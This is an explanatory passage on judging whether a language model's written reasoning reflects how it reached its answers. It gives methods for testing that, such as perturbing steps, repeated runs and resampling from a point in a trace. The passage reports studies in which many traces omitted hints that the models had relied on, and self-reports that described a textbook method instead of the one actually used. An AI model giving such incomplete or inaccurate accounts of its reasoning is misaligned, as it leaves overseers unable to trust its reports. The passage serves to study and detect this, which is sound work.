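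The Seki example doesn't favor confidence over argument either, since the model rated its confidence at 4 both times. Every model gave its rating after its reasoning, so it could have inferred the rating from the text, as an outside reader might, though the study had no such reader. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, which covered far more traces, found that expressions of uncertainty often didn't predict whether the answer was right. Confidence in a trace is a weak signal that works better in some models than in others. In this study, it predicted GPT-4o's decisions fairly well, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the relationship vanished when Jeripity Venkata combined all the instructions.

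### Rules for relying on a trace

A step is the strongest evidence of how the model reached its answer when the answer depends on that step. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, damaging the trace affected answers most on hard questions, where the model needed its written work. If a trace contains "30 × 24 = 720" and changing 720 to 730 changes the final answer, the model was using that step. Following Garcia, the tester should first remove any line that states the answer.

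A model's expression of doubt is some reason to check its answer. The small correlation in Jeripity Venkata's study and the better separation of right from wrong answers after longer reasoning both support this, but neither justifies treating a stated confidence of "80%" as an 80% chance that the answer is right.

When a trace gives a reason for preferring one answer, such as the painter's style, that reason is weak evidence of how the model reached the answer until someone has tested it. A trace that never mentions the user's remark is even weaker evidence that the remark had no effect, because in the 12 models Young tested, between 10% and 60% of the traces that should have mentioned relying on a hint did not.

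When a user asks a model what influenced it, the wording of the question matters more than whether it comes before or after the answer. "What could have biased you?" invites a list of everything suspicious in the prompt, while "What changed your answer?" is at least about this answer. Since advance notice seems to alter the behavior, it is probably better to let the model answer first and then ask in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question can't affect later work. *The Self-Report Inversion* didn't test that arrangement, and as the addition case shows, a model asked afterwards may describe a textbook method instead of the one it used. If people need a method they can follow, the model should write the steps before the answer, though this may change the method.

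Length, detail and clear structure aren't reasons to trust a trace more. In Chen and colleagues' tests, traces that didn't mention a hint the model had used tended to be longer, and the wrong traces that Li and colleagues collected were still coherent. A detail is useful when a reader can check it, as with a date or an intermediate sum. A reader can't check a statement like "I felt a slight pull toward Bruges" without access to the model's activations or output probabilities.

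The best outside check is still to run the question many times with and without the suspected influence, such as the user's remark about Ghent. With 100 runs of each version, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7 percentage points, so a drop from 60% to 45% in how often the model gives the original answer is fairly good evidence that the remark mattered. With ten runs of each, the same drop would be almost no evidence.

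*Thought Branches* (2025) restarts a model from different points in its trace and compares the answers, which can help researchers find where an influence entered. For the painter, they could keep the first half of the trace, delete the user's remark and have the model finish the trace a hundred times. If the model still favored Ghent as strongly as before, the first half of the trace would already contain the remark's effect, whether or not it mentioned the remark.

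A second reading can also help, but its findings need checking. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) had models reread their own solutions in a new conversation and look for clearly illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed such a step, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56. The researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. The result may show only that the model can find the fault when it reads the text afresh, as another careful reader could.
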